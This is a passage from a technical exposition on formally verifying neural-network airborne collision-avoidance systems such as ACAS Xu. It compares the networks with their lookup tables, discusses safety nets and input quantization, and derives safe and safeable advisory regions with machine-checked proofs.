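Verification is much faster than in 2017, when Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1 and failed on four others. Judging by their number and outcome, the first 45 queries in the 2026 results appear to test property 1 on the 45 networks. PyRAT proved each one in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds. Hardware accounts for part of the difference, since the 2026 machine had a GPU. In the same results, α,β-CROWN found each of the first six counterexamples in under half a second.

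The competition checks properties 3 and 4 on three networks that the 2017 study left out. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have 60 seconds or more until they lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" is then a sensible answer even with an intruder dead ahead, so any of the 47 violations that come from these extra queries are not faults.

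Several tools score 100% on the benchmark, so it no longer separates the best verifiers, and newer tests are harder. VNN-LIB 2.0, a revised format for stating queries, allows a single query to include several networks or several copies of one network. Katz and colleagues tried such queries in 2017 to check that similar inputs always produce similar scores, but two copies double the number of ReLUs, and the team succeeded only on small networks. The 2026 competition added two sets of 50 ACAS Xu queries in the new format. In the set named "isomorphic", 46 properties hold and 4 fail. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, and the next best tool solved 40.

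### Why ten proofs would not show that collisions are avoided

Even if a new set of 45 networks satisfied all ten properties, most encounters would still be unchecked. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network, and the regions that the properties cover can be tiny. The region of property 3, for example, takes up about one part in 40 million of the full range of distances, angles and speeds in property 7.

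Properties 1, 2, 6, 7 and 10 have little to do with collisions and mostly guard against unnecessary alerts. Property 1 does not determine the advisory, because "clear of conflict" can score below 1,500 while another advisory scores lower still.

Property 3 only rules out "clear of conflict", so a network that advises a turn in the wrong direction would satisfy it. It also applies too late to help. At the speeds in its region, the aircraft close at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they pass in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 30 ft. The intruder can start at most about 110 ft to one side and drift less than 50 ft further, so the aircraft pass within 200 ft of each other horizontally. If they are at the same altitude, an NMAC follows whatever the network advises.

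All ten properties are also open-loop, so they leave out how each advisory changes the next encounter state and which network is used next. Bak and Tran found closed-loop collisions with these same 45 networks. Katz and colleagues had already proposed in 2017 to combine their solver with an analysis of the regions in which a table's advisories are safe, to verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions.

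## Checking the network against its table

The ten benchmark properties leave most encounters unchecked, but the table gives an advisory for every state on its grid. The table can therefore serve as a full specification, which the network meets if it issues the table's advisory in every state. However, the result depends on the rule for assigning advisories between grid points, and the check must cover hundreds of thousands of regions or more, instead of a handful.

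### When close scores guarantee the same advisory

Let $a^*$ be the table's best advisory in state $s$, and suppose that each of the network's scores lies within $e$ of the table's. If $a^*$ leads every other advisory by more than $2e$, the network picks $a^*$ too. For any other advisory $a$,

$$\tilde Q(s,a^*) \;\ge\; Q(s,a^*) - e \;>\; Q(s,a) + e \;\ge\; \tilde Q(s,a)$$

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the lead.

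Suppose every network score is within $e = 0.5$ of the table's score, and the table's best score is 10. If the runner-up scores 8.8, the lead is 1.2. The network then gives the best advisory at least 9.5 and the runner-up at most 9.3, so it keeps them in the right order. If the runner-up scores 9.2, the lead is 0.8. The network could then give the best advisory 9.5 and the runner-up 9.7, and issue the wrong one. It could also get the order right, because a lead above $2e$ is sufficient but not necessary.

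The asymmetric loss penalizes the network only lightly for overrating the best advisory. This error is harmless in a single state, but it can lead to the wrong advisory when the system averages scores, as in the earlier example where a score of 12 instead of 10 turned a climb into a descent.

If every score in every state is within $e$ of the table's, every weighted average of the scores is too, and the system issues the table's advisory whenever the best average leads the next best by more than $2e$. The same holds for the worst score across several intruders. In the example, $e$ was 2 and the best average led by 0.5, so this condition did not guarantee the table's advisory.

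On the grid, engineers can find $e$ by running the network at every point and recording the largest error. The average error isn't enough, because the argument fails if the error exceeds $e$ at even one state. Between grid points, they need a verifier. If the system reads the table at the nearest grid point, the table's score for each advisory is a constant $Q_a$ throughout the cell around that point. The verifier then needs two queries per advisory to check whether the network's score can rise above $Q_a + e$ or fall below $Q_a - e$ anywhere in the cell.

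### Why the condition fails at the borders between advisories

Reading a table at the nearest grid point makes its scores jump halfway between neighbouring points. A ReLU network is continuous, so near each jump it must err by at least half the jump's size. For example, suppose the score for climbing is 10 at one grid point and 4 at the next. If the network outputs 7 on the border between the two cells, it errs by 3 on both sides, and any other value makes the error larger on one side.

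The $2e$ condition therefore always fails somewhere along a border where the advisory changes. Suppose advisory $a$ leads $b$ by $d_1$ on one side, and $b$ leads $a$ by $d_2$ on the other. The difference between the two scores jumps by $d_1 + d_2$, so at least one of the scores jumps by half of that or more. The error is then at least a quarter of $d_1 + d_2$, which gives

$$2e \;\ge\; \frac{d_1+d_2}{2} \;\ge\; \min(d_1,d_2)$$

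The smaller lead never exceeds $2e$, however large and well trained the network is. The network may still agree with the table in most of both cells. But it will normally switch from $a$ to $b$ a little to one side of the table's border, and it will disagree with the table in the strip between the switch and the border.

Some jumps in the table's scores are large. The ACAS Xu table used by Julian and colleagues includes a penalty on "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a turn and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 ft of each other. Far from the intruder, this penalty makes the score drop abruptly from about 0 to about −15, so a continuous network must be wrong by about 7.5 at the edge. The team removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output, using a formula for the closest approach. In simulation, this closed about three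 quarters of the gap in NMAC probability between the first array of networks and the table.

This repair makes verification harder because the formula contains a division and a square root, which verifiers' linear queries cannot express. A proof about the network alone then no longer applies to the advisories the system issues.

### What an agreement rate counts

Julian and Kochenderfer reported in 2019 that their VerticalCAS networks issue the table's advisory 94.9% of the time and their HorizontalCAS networks 97.9%. If these percentages are shares of the grid states the networks cover, the VerticalCAS networks disagree with their table in about 48,000 of 935,000 states, and the HorizontalCAS networks in about 45,000 of 2.15 million. We can't tell from these rates whether any of the disagreements is dangerous.

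An agreement rate gives every grid state the same weight, so it depends on where the designers placed the grid points. HorizontalCAS has 32 distances between 0 and 56,000 ft, and nine of them are below 500 ft. More than a quarter of the grid states therefore lie inside the NMAC radius, although that circle covers less than 0.01% of the area within 56,000 ft. If the aircraft are also at the same altitude, it is too late for any turn to help.

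Distant encounters also raise the agreement rate because their advisories are easy to match. In the ACAS Xu table studied in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021), 95% of the advisories beyond 10,000 ft are "clear of conflict", so a network that always issued that advisory would agree with the table in 95% of those states. Below 5,000 ft, only 15% of the advisories are "clear of conflict", 38% are strong left turns and 36% are strong right turns. The networks in the study agreed with the table less often as the distance shrank.

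A network can agree with its table at a very high rate and still have a fatal fault. For example, a HorizontalCAS network could turn the wrong way only when the intruder is 5,000, 7,000 or 9,000 ft away, within 9 degrees of dead ahead, and within 9 degrees of the opposite heading. Those conditions cover 36 of the network's 53,792 grid states, so it would agree with the table at 99.93% of them. But an intruder approaching head-on spends about 14 seconds in the cells around those 36 states.

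Other disagreements with the table help. Julian and colleagues describe one simulated encounter in which their network alerted seven seconds before the table would have, and another in which it turned the opposite way. In both, the network avoided an NMAC that the table did not. They suggest that a continuous network interpolates better than a table read at the nearest grid point. If they are right, forcing the network to copy the table's steps loses some of this improvement.

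### Comparing network and table box by box

A verifier can replace the rate with a list of the places where disagreement is possible. The procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the state space into boxes along the table's grid.
2. For each box, compute the set of advisories that the network can issue anywhere inside it.
3. Compare that set with the advisories that the table allows in the box, and mark the box as failed if the network can issue any other.

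Where the table allows only one of the five advisories, the second step takes up to four queries, one for each forbidden advisory. Merging neighbouring boxes that have the same advisory reduces the number of queries.

The result depends on how the boxes relate to the grid points. One option is to centre a cell on each point and allow only that point's advisory, which matches a table read at the nearest point. The other option is to put the grid points at the corners and allow the advisory of any corner. Suppose the grid points lie at 0, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 ft, and the table advises a left turn at the first two and "clear of conflict" at the others. The table then switches at 1,500 ft:

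| Distance at which the network switches | Cells centred on grid points | Boxes with grid points at the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | Pass | Pass |
| 1,700 ft | Fail | Pass |
| 2,100 ft | Fail | Fail |

A check on centred cells fails at almost every border between advisories, for the reason given above. A check on corner boxes allows a border to be out of place by less than a grid step, but it can also pass a network that disagrees with the table at a grid point. For example, if the table advised "clear of conflict" at only one grid point in a row, with left turns on either side, a network that always advised a left turn would pass.

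Damour and colleagues used corner boxes for ACAS Xu. With distance, bearing, relative heading and both speeds as inputs, the grid has about 36.8 million boxes. They reduced the number to 304,000 by fixing the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s. They considered only $\tau = 0$, when the aircraft have already lost vertical separation.

The first verifier run was DeepPoly, which propagates bounds without splitting and took about 15 minutes for each kind of network. The boxes it could not settle went to the complete solvers Reluplex and Planet, which needed another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly succeeded where the scores were far apart and failed where they were close, mostly where the table orders a turn and the advisory therefore matters most.

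In 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, so passing means exact agreement throughout the box. The other 13% contain a border between advisories, and the network may issue any corner's advisory at any point in these boxes and still pass. Passing therefore does not establish relative safety, because a corner's advisory may be unsafe at the point where the network issues it.

The speed restriction is a second gap. The team justified it by noting that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, because advisories for slower aircraft are similar. That is a plausible reason to start with these speeds, but it doesn't prove anything about the others. If the remaining boxes were equally hard, checking the full set on the same setup would take eight to ten months for each kind of network, although the work is easy to divide among machines.

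Checking against corner boxes can also reject a correct network when the table is interpolated. Suppose that at one corner the advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 7, and at the next corner 0, 10 and 7. Halfway between, interpolation gives 5, 5 and 7, so the table issues C, but the check rejects C because it is best at neither corner. Sources disagree on whether ACAS Xu interpolates. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, agree with the 2018 study that the system reads the table at the nearest grid point, while Christensen and colleagues describe the original implementations as interpolating.

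### Safety Nets: keeping the table where the network fails

A network that fails on some boxes can still be used. Damour and colleagues kept the failed boxes in a small extract of the table, the *safety net*. In flight, a module checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table's entries, and otherwise it runs the network. Better training makes the extract smaller, but even a poor network gives a correct system if the extract is large enough. The stored boxes took up at most a tenth as much memory as the networks.

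Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built such systems for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS in 2026 and published the code. They call the combination a Safety Net. They ran each network at every grid point and stored the points where it disagreed with the table, rather than proving anything about boxes.

To find the smallest combination, they varied four design choices:

| Choice | Options compared | Best |
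|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3 to 5 |
| Units per layer | 25, 50, 100, 150, 200 | About 50 to 100 |
| Nonlinear step | ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU | ReLU |
| Training target | All scores, or only which advisory is best | Only which advisory is best |

Christensen and colleagues trained every combination five times, on all the grid states at once. A separate test set would serve no purpose, because the task is to memorise a finite function. In the smaller networks, training only on the best advisory instead of the scores cut the median number of stored points by a factor of ten or more. Damour and colleagues had found that learning the scores worked better, and Christensen and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the different shapes of the networks.

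| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 layers of 100 units |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

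The run times, measured on a workstation, are far below the one second between advisories, and both systems would fit in current flight management computers. Christensen and colleagues compare them with the 4 GiB needed for a table-based ACAS X, which overstates the savings because the tables they compressed are much smaller. The networks store only the best advisory, so the fair comparison is with a plain list of best advisories. At one byte per grid point, such a list takes 35 MiB for VerticalCAS and 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, less than either Safety Net, and it matches the table exactly.

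The exceptions take up a lot of space mainly because of how the program stores them, using about 280 bytes each for VerticalCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS system to about 20 MiB. That would still be larger than the plain list, which takes about 17 MiB with two advisories packed into each byte.

The case for Safety Nets therefore depends on larger tables. The same team estimates that a grid over the full operating range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 here. If 40 such networks were still right at 99.65% of the points, they would leave about 170 million exceptions. At 21 bytes each, those would take about 3.5 GB, which is far less than a plain list would need but seven times the available memory. Better networks or tighter storage might close the gap, but nobody has shown this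 yet.

Dropping the scores has another drawback. ACAS X needs them to handle uncertain states and several intruders, and a network trained only on the best advisory cannot supply them. The stored exceptions would also need to include all the scores, which would make them larger. Christensen and colleagues correctly point out that omitting the scores makes no difference at a grid point, but this applies only to a single intruder in a perfectly known state.

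### Rounding the inputs turns enumeration into a proof

Christensen and colleagues promise "100% correct outputs across the entire discretized input space", which covers only the grid points. The intruder's real position almost never falls on a grid point. Between the points an ordinary network could issue any advisory, so testing it at every grid point would only be simulation on a larger scale.

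Their claim does reach real inputs, because the system rounds every input to the nearest grid point before doing anything else. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, proposed this step as a way of verifying ACAS Xu networks. If $q$ is the rounding function and $f$ the network, the system computes

$$f^q(x) = f(q(x)), \qquad q(x) \in S$$

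where $S$ is a finite set. Infinitely many inputs now lead to finitely many network runs. To prove that every input in a region $P$ gives a permitted output, it is enough to run the network on each member of $\{q(x) : x \in P\}$. This check is both sound and complete.

Enumeration also avoids the rounding errors that undermine fast verifiers, because it runs the actual program, while Reluplex and its successors analyse an idealised network. However, the check must use the same arithmetic as the aircraft. A flight computer may round a near-tie differently from a workstation, so engineers should repeat a workstation sweep on the flight hardware or on an exact simulation of it.

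Jia and Rinard tested the method on property 9, which requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby. The original table was not available to them. Its owners said that regulations prevented them from sharing the training data or source code, so outsiders cannot check the famous 45 networks against the table they replace. The pair modified HorizontalCAS to include four speeds for each aircraft, which gave 860,672 grid states per network, and trained two networks:

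| | 5 layers of 50 units | 7 layers of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Property 9 with the verifier ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| Property 9 by enumeration | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 states | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

Enumeration used one processor core, and its running time barely depends on what happens inside the network. The time in the last row is an upper limit for checking any property, or many properties together, because one pass over the grid computes all the outputs. Rounding made the network about 2% slower to run.

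The check has to cover every grid point that some input in the region rounds to, even if that point lies outside the region. Jia and Rinard define this set correctly, but their test appears to leave some points out. Property 9 covers bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and the grid has points at −0.471, −0.314 and −0.157. A bearing of −0.4 rounds to −0.471, which is outside the region. They checked 60 states, which matches the count for the two bearings inside the region, and the third would add 30 more. Adding those states would be easy and would not noticeably change the timings, but the proof is incomplete without them.

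HorizontalCAS has a grid point every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding to the nearest one can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 9,000 ft, this moves the intruder's assumed position about 700 ft sideways, which is more than the NMAC radius. The advisory is then correct for a noticeably different encounter. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because the ACAS Xu table, read at the nearest grid point, performed well in simulation. The proof therefore establishes agreement with the table, but the safety of the table's rounded advisories still depends on simulation.

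A finer grid would reduce the shift, and Jia and Rinard suggest using one so that the network fills in between the table's points. But the table has no entries at the added points, so enumeration could check safety properties there, though not agreement with the table. Halving the spacing of one input also roughly doubles the number of states, so halving it for all five would give about 32 times as many.

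### Comparing one network with another

Engineers may change a network after verifying it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits or by *pruning*, which removes connections or units. They can avoid repeating the full verification by comparing the new network's scores directly with the original's. If the original scores are within $e$ of the table's and the new scores are within $\delta$ of the original ones, the new scores are within $e + \delta$ of the table's. The new network then chooses the same advisory as the table wherever the table's best advisory leads the next best by more than $2(e + \delta)$.

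To find $\delta$, Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, merge the two networks into one, which gives both the same input and subtracts one set of outputs from the other in a final layer. If one network has fewer layers, they pad it with layers that pass values on unchanged. An existing method for bounding a network's outputs can then bound the difference. Xiang and Shao used this to verify ACAS Xu networks faster by analysing smaller networks in their place. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies the same idea to pruned networks. If the outputs differ by at most $\tau$ (here an error bound, not a time), a margin above $2\tau$ in the pruned network proves the property for the original.

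Standard verifiers give loose bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs because they do not fully track how closely the networks' values move together. *Differential verification* instead carries a bound on the difference through both networks, layer by layer. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), the bounds are tighter if the networks have the same architecture and similar weights. Pruning whole units breaks the match between layers, and *SimCert* (2026) restores it by filling the gaps with units whose value is always zero. However, its certificates are probabilistic, so they cannot rule out a rare dangerous input.

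A tight bound on the difference between two networks' scores does not prove that they always choose the same advisory. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found that tracking the difference did not help to prove this. Whether the choices match also depends on how far the best score leads the others, which the bound does not measure. The method is therefore most useful for a network whose leads are already known.

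*MUC-G4* (2025) instead reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify a compressed version. When a verifier rules out a combination of on and off ReLUs in the original, the same combination is often impossible in the compressed version. Reuse worked better for networks with lower-precision weights than for pruned networks, because pruning disturbs the on/off patterns more. The running time was still unsatisfactory, partly because the experiments used a conventional linear-programming solver instead of a modern verifier.

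## Deriving the region where an advisory is safe

A network that matches its table also copies the table's mistakes, so finding dangerous advisories requires a standard independent of both, which the flight equations provide. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) derived such a standard for the climb and descend advisories of ACAS X while the system was still in development. For each advisory, they calculated the path of an ownship that only just complies, then found the intruder positions that stay clear of that path.

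### The path under one advisory

Three values describe a vertical advisory. The direction $w$ is +1 if the ownship must fly at or above a target vertical rate, and −1 if it must fly at or below it. The other two are the target rate $v_{lo}$ and the lowest acceleration $a_{lo}$ with which the pilot moves towards it. ACAS X has 16 such advisories, including these:

| Advisory | $w$ | $v_{lo}$ (ft/min) | $a_{lo}$ |
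|---|---|---|---|
| Do not descend faster than 500 ft/min | +1 | −500 | $g/4$ |
| Do not climb | −1 | 0 | $g/4$ |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | +1 | +1,500 | $g/4$ |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | +1 | +2,500 | $g/3$ |

The model assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, and that the intruder keeps its vertical rate. It measures altitude from the ownship's starting point and vertical rates relative to the intruder's, so the intruder stays at a fixed height $h$. If the ownship starts at a vertical rate $v$ below the target, its height after $t$ seconds of minimal compliance with a climb advisory is

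$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a_{lo}}{2}t^2 + v\,t & \text{if } 0 \le t < \dfrac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}} \\[2ex] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The first part is a parabola, flown at constant acceleration, and the second is a straight line at the target rate. The subtracted term is how much lower the ownship ends up because it cannot reach the target rate at once. Descend advisories use the mirror image.

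Suppose an ownship in level flight receives "climb at least 1,500 ft/min" (25 ft/s) ten seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. At $g/4$, or about 8 ft/s², it takes 3.1 seconds to reach the target rate, and the subtracted term is 39 ft. After ten seconds, the ownship is $250 - 39 = 211$ ft higher. If the intruder is flying level 100 ft above the ownship's starting altitude, the ownship passes 111 ft above it, and the gap keeps growing. If the intruder is 150 ft above, the gap is only 61 ft, which is an NMAC. A descent at the same rate would have left a gap of 361 ft.

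The *safe region* of a climb advisory contains every intruder position that the NMAC zone never touches along this path. With horizontal distance $r$ and closing speed $r_v$, an intruder at height $h$ is in the region if

$$\text{for every } t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h < h_n(t) - 100$$

In the example, the safe region ends 111 ft above the ownship's starting altitude. It includes no positions above the path, because a pilot who climbs harder than the advisory requires is still obeying it. An intruder 400 ft above the starting altitude would be 189 ft clear of the minimal path after ten seconds, but a faster climb could bring the ownship up to it.

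The formula describes a head-on encounter, and a simple correction extends it to other angles. If the intruder's straight path would pass $n$ ft to one side of the ownship, the 500 ft radius shrinks to $\sqrt{500^2 - n^2}$. The radius is 400 ft when $n = 300$, and an NMAC is impossible when $n > 500$.

### Why an unknown closing speed forces a worst case

When the aircraft meet head-on, they stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally for $1000/r_v$ seconds. This duration matters when the ownship is still descending, but not in the climb example, where the vertical gap is smallest at the start.

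Suppose the ownship is descending at 500 ft/min (8.3 ft/s) and receives "do not descend faster than 500 ft/min". The intruder flies level 250 ft below, and the aircraft lose horizontal separation in ten seconds. By then the ownship has descended 83 ft, leaving a vertical gap of 167 ft. If the aircraft close at 1,000 ft/s, the horizontal conflict lasts one second and the gap is still 158 ft when it ends. At 50 ft/s, the conflict lasts 20 seconds, by which time the ownship has descended to the intruder's altitude.

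The VerticalCAS networks receive the time $\tau$ until horizontal separation is lost, but not the closing speed, so they cannot distinguish these two encounters. Julian and colleagues therefore took the limit as the closing speed goes to zero, where the aircraft may never regain horizontal separation. An advisory then counts as safe only if it keeps the aircraft vertically apart at every moment after $\tau$. This over-approximation is only modestly conservative for VerticalCAS, because all of its "do not descend" and climb advisories eventually stop a descent. The 500 ft/min limit in the example allows the descent to continue, so in the worst case it would be unsafe for any level intruder below.

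### A machine-checked proof

The picture of a path and a zone around it is not yet a proof. Pilots choose among infinitely many compliant paths, and the system can change its advisory at any time. Jeannin and his co-authors wrote the encounter as a small program in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its central formula, $p \rightarrow [\alpha]\,q$, means that every run of the program $\alpha$ that starts in a state satisfying $p$ ends in a state satisfying $q$. Here $p$ places the intruder in the safe region of the first advisory, and $q$ is the absence of an NMAC. The program repeats this cycle any number of times:

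1. The system keeps its advisory, or picks any other advisory whose safe region contains the intruder.
2. The pilot picks any vertical acceleration.
3. The aircraft fly for any length of time, provided that the ownship has reached the target rate or is accelerating towards it at $a_{lo}$ or more.

Since a run can stop at any moment, proving $q$ at the end of every run also proves it throughout the encounter. The proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that each cycle preserves, which here is that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof. Because the proof uses symbols instead of numbers for the accelerations, speeds and size of the NMAC zone, the result carries over to other values and to later versions of ACAS X. The team also proved a version in which the pilot reacts late.

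The condition "for every $t$" is convenient in a proof but slow to compute. The researchers therefore derived a set of plain inequalities and used KeYmaera to check that the two forms are equivalent. For the level ownship in the example, the relevant inequality is $h < 25\tau - 39 - 100$, with $\tau$ at least 3.1 seconds. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two forms as a case study in refactoring a model while preserving its safety proof.

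### Safeable regions

ACAS X designers told the team that this standard was too strict. To avoid disturbing pilots, the system often begins with "clear of conflict" or a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the threat grows. The mild advisory may be unsafe if the pilot follows it forever, but pilots are not meant to do so.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore derived regions for advisories that are merely safeable, meaning that a later change can still make them safe. To calculate such a region, they follow the advisory for one step of $\varepsilon$ seconds along two extreme paths. The lowest path is the minimal one from before. The highest needs upper limits on how hard the pilot responds, typically an acceleration of $g/2$ and a climb rate of 10,000 ft/min. For a climb advisory, the position is safeable if at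 least one of these holds:

- The ownship clears the intruder from above if it takes the lowest path and then follows the strongest *strengthening*, a faster climb.
- The ownship clears the intruder from below if it takes the highest path and then follows the strongest *reversal*, a descent.

Every compliant pilot ends the step between the lowest and highest paths. The strengthening works from every path if it works from the lowest, and the reversal does if it works from the highest.

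Return to the level ownship told to climb at 1,500 ft/min. Let the step last one second, and let the strongest advisory in either direction be 2,500 ft/min at $g/3$. These are the heights of a level intruder, relative to the ownship's starting altitude, for which each option works at any closing speed:

| Horizontal separation lost in | Keep the climb | Strengthen after 1 s | Reverse after 1 s | Climb is unsafeable |
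|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Below +111 ft | Below +226 ft | Above −111 ft | Nowhere |
| 5 s | Below −14 ft | Below +18 ft | Above +87 ft | +18 to +87 ft |

With ten seconds left, a stronger climb clears the intruder 150 ft above by 176 ft, and no level intruder makes the advisory unsafeable. With five seconds left, an intruder between 18 and 87 ft above is too high to climb over and too low to pass beneath once the ownship has climbed for a second. An immediate descent at 1,500 ft/min would have avoided it. Safeable regions therefore show when a wrong advisory can no longer be corrected.

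"Clear of conflict" sets no target rate, so it needs its own rule. Jeannin and his co-authors treat it as acceptable if some other advisory would still be safe after a further step in which the pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit.

The safeable condition is sufficient but not necessary for an advisory to be correctable. It requires a single follow-up advisory that works wherever the pilot's response leaves the ownship at the end of the step, whereas the real system chooses the follow-up based on the ownship's actual position.

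### From one step to the whole encounter

The stricter property that Julian and colleagues checked, a safeable advisory whenever one exists, rules out NMACs by induction:

1. The encounter begins in a state with a safeable advisory, and the system issues it.
2. No NMAC occurs during the next step, by the definition of safeable.
3. At the end of the step, a strengthening or a reversal is safe. A safe advisory is also safeable, so the system again has a safeable advisory to issue.
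4. The system issues a safeable advisory, and the argument repeats from step 2.

The 2016 paper contains a machine-checked proof of all of this except the existence claim in step 3. It proves that if every advisory in a sequence is safeable when the system issues it, no NMAC occurs, however long the sequence is. The program in the theorem discards any run in which the new advisory fails the safeable test, so the theorem would hold even if the system ran out of safeable advisories. Jeannin and colleagues expected that one would always exist but acknowledged that they had not proved it.

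Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, describe their later theorems as guaranteeing a follow-up advisory. Their definition of the region requires that one exist but allows its target rate to be any number. ACAS X has a fixed list of advisories, and VerticalCAS also restricts which ones can follow which, so a proof for a particular system would still need to show that a permitted advisory is always strong enough.

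The argument also depends on the system choosing a safeable advisory whenever one exists. For a network, this is an open-loop property that a verifier can check once straight lines replace the regions' curved borders.

### What the regions revealed about the ACAS X table

The core table of ACAS X divides a five-dimensional state space into 29,212,664 interpolation regions, the boxes between its grid points. Proving each box safe was infeasible, so Jeannin and his co-authors checked the advisories at grid points against the safe regions. They counted a state as a counterexample only if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory would have met it. States in which no advisory meets the condition are *unresolvable*.

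A first check covered 4,461,600 head-on states in version 12 of the table. The advisory met the condition in 99% of them, 11,524 were unresolvable, and 32,782 were counterexamples. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) then checked every combination of grid values in version 13. The 2016 paper repeated this with the safeable condition, under 16 assumptions about how quickly and how hard pilots respond. Its checks took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

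| Table version | Condition | States | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Safe | 4.46 million | 32,782 (0.7%) |
| 13, immediate response | Safe | 648.6 billion | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |
| 13, response after 3 seconds | Safe | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion (2.3%) |
| 13, range over 16 assumptions | Safeable | 648.6 billion | 32 to 899 million (0.005% to 0.14%) |

The percentages for the stricter condition may be too low. The 2016 paper found a similar number of counterexamples, about 15 billion, but had applied that condition only to the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". As a share of those states, the counterexamples would be nearly 8%. Most of them are mild advisories that the system can still correct, so the safeable count is much smaller.

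Some of the advisories create a new danger. In one case, the ownship is climbing at 33 ft/s, and the intruder is 600 ft above it and descending at 25 ft/s. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 200 ft/s. Without an advisory, the ownship would be more than 400 ft above the intruder by the time they lose horizontal separation. The table issues "do not climb", so the ownship levels off after climbing another 68 ft, and the intruder enters its NMAC zone about 17.5 seconds after the advisory.

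Jeannin and colleagues traced a similar case mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving that estimate. The developers had also found the "do not climb" problem independently in simulation and were correcting it in the next version.

The safeable counterexamples are rarer but more serious. In one, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the intruder, 300 ft above, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. The strongest descent available is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps gaining on the ownship, and they are in horizontal conflict for seven seconds. A reversal would also take effect too late. A "do not descend" advisory would have been safeable from the start.

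The team ran many of the original counterexamples through the full ACAS X system as stress tests, and the system resolved many of them with later advisories. The team also turned the safeable counterexamples into short encounters for the developers to use in testing.

This comparison covered every grid point, but the paper describes it as a test rather than a verification because ACAS X interpolates between those points. It also assumed perfect sensors and left out the online costs. A counterexample therefore warrants investigation but does not prove that the aircraft would collide.

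### Turns

Turn advisories need their own regions. Adler and Jeannin (2019), in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Turning Maneuvers in UAVs*, derived them for an ownship that turns at constant speed through less than 90 degrees and then flies straight. Its path is a circular arc followed by a line. The unsafe area extends 500 ft to each side of this path, forming a ring segment around the arc and a strip around the line. A circle around the starting point closes off the near end. For example, an aircraft flying at 200 ft/s and turning at 3 degrees per second has a turn radius of about 3,820 ft, so the ring runs from about 3,320 to 4,320 ft from the centre of the turn.

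This result is much weaker than the one for climbs and descents. It assumes a stationary intruder, such as a hovering drone or a fixed obstacle, because the ownship's path relative to a moving intruder would not be a circular arc. The derivation also needs a final angle for the turn, but ACAS Xu advises only a turn rate. Adler and Jeannin proved the "for every moment" form in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, but had not finished the machine proof for the inequalities. They left a safeable version, which would remove the need for a fixed angle, to future work.

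### An intruder that manoeuvres

The climb and descend results also assume that the intruder flies predictably, and small deviations can invalidate them. In the first example, the intruder started 100 ft above the ownship, which climbed past it and cleared it by 111 ft. If the intruder accelerates upward at 1 ft/s², it gains 50 ft in ten seconds, which reduces the gap to 61 ft and results in an NMAC.

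Cleaveland and her co-authors treat the encounter as a game. The ownship picks its acceleration without knowing the intruder's, and the intruder can then change its own acceleration, up to a limit $c$, as often as it likes. *Differential game logic* extends differential dynamic logic to such games. A proof in this logic shows that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way of flying that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does.

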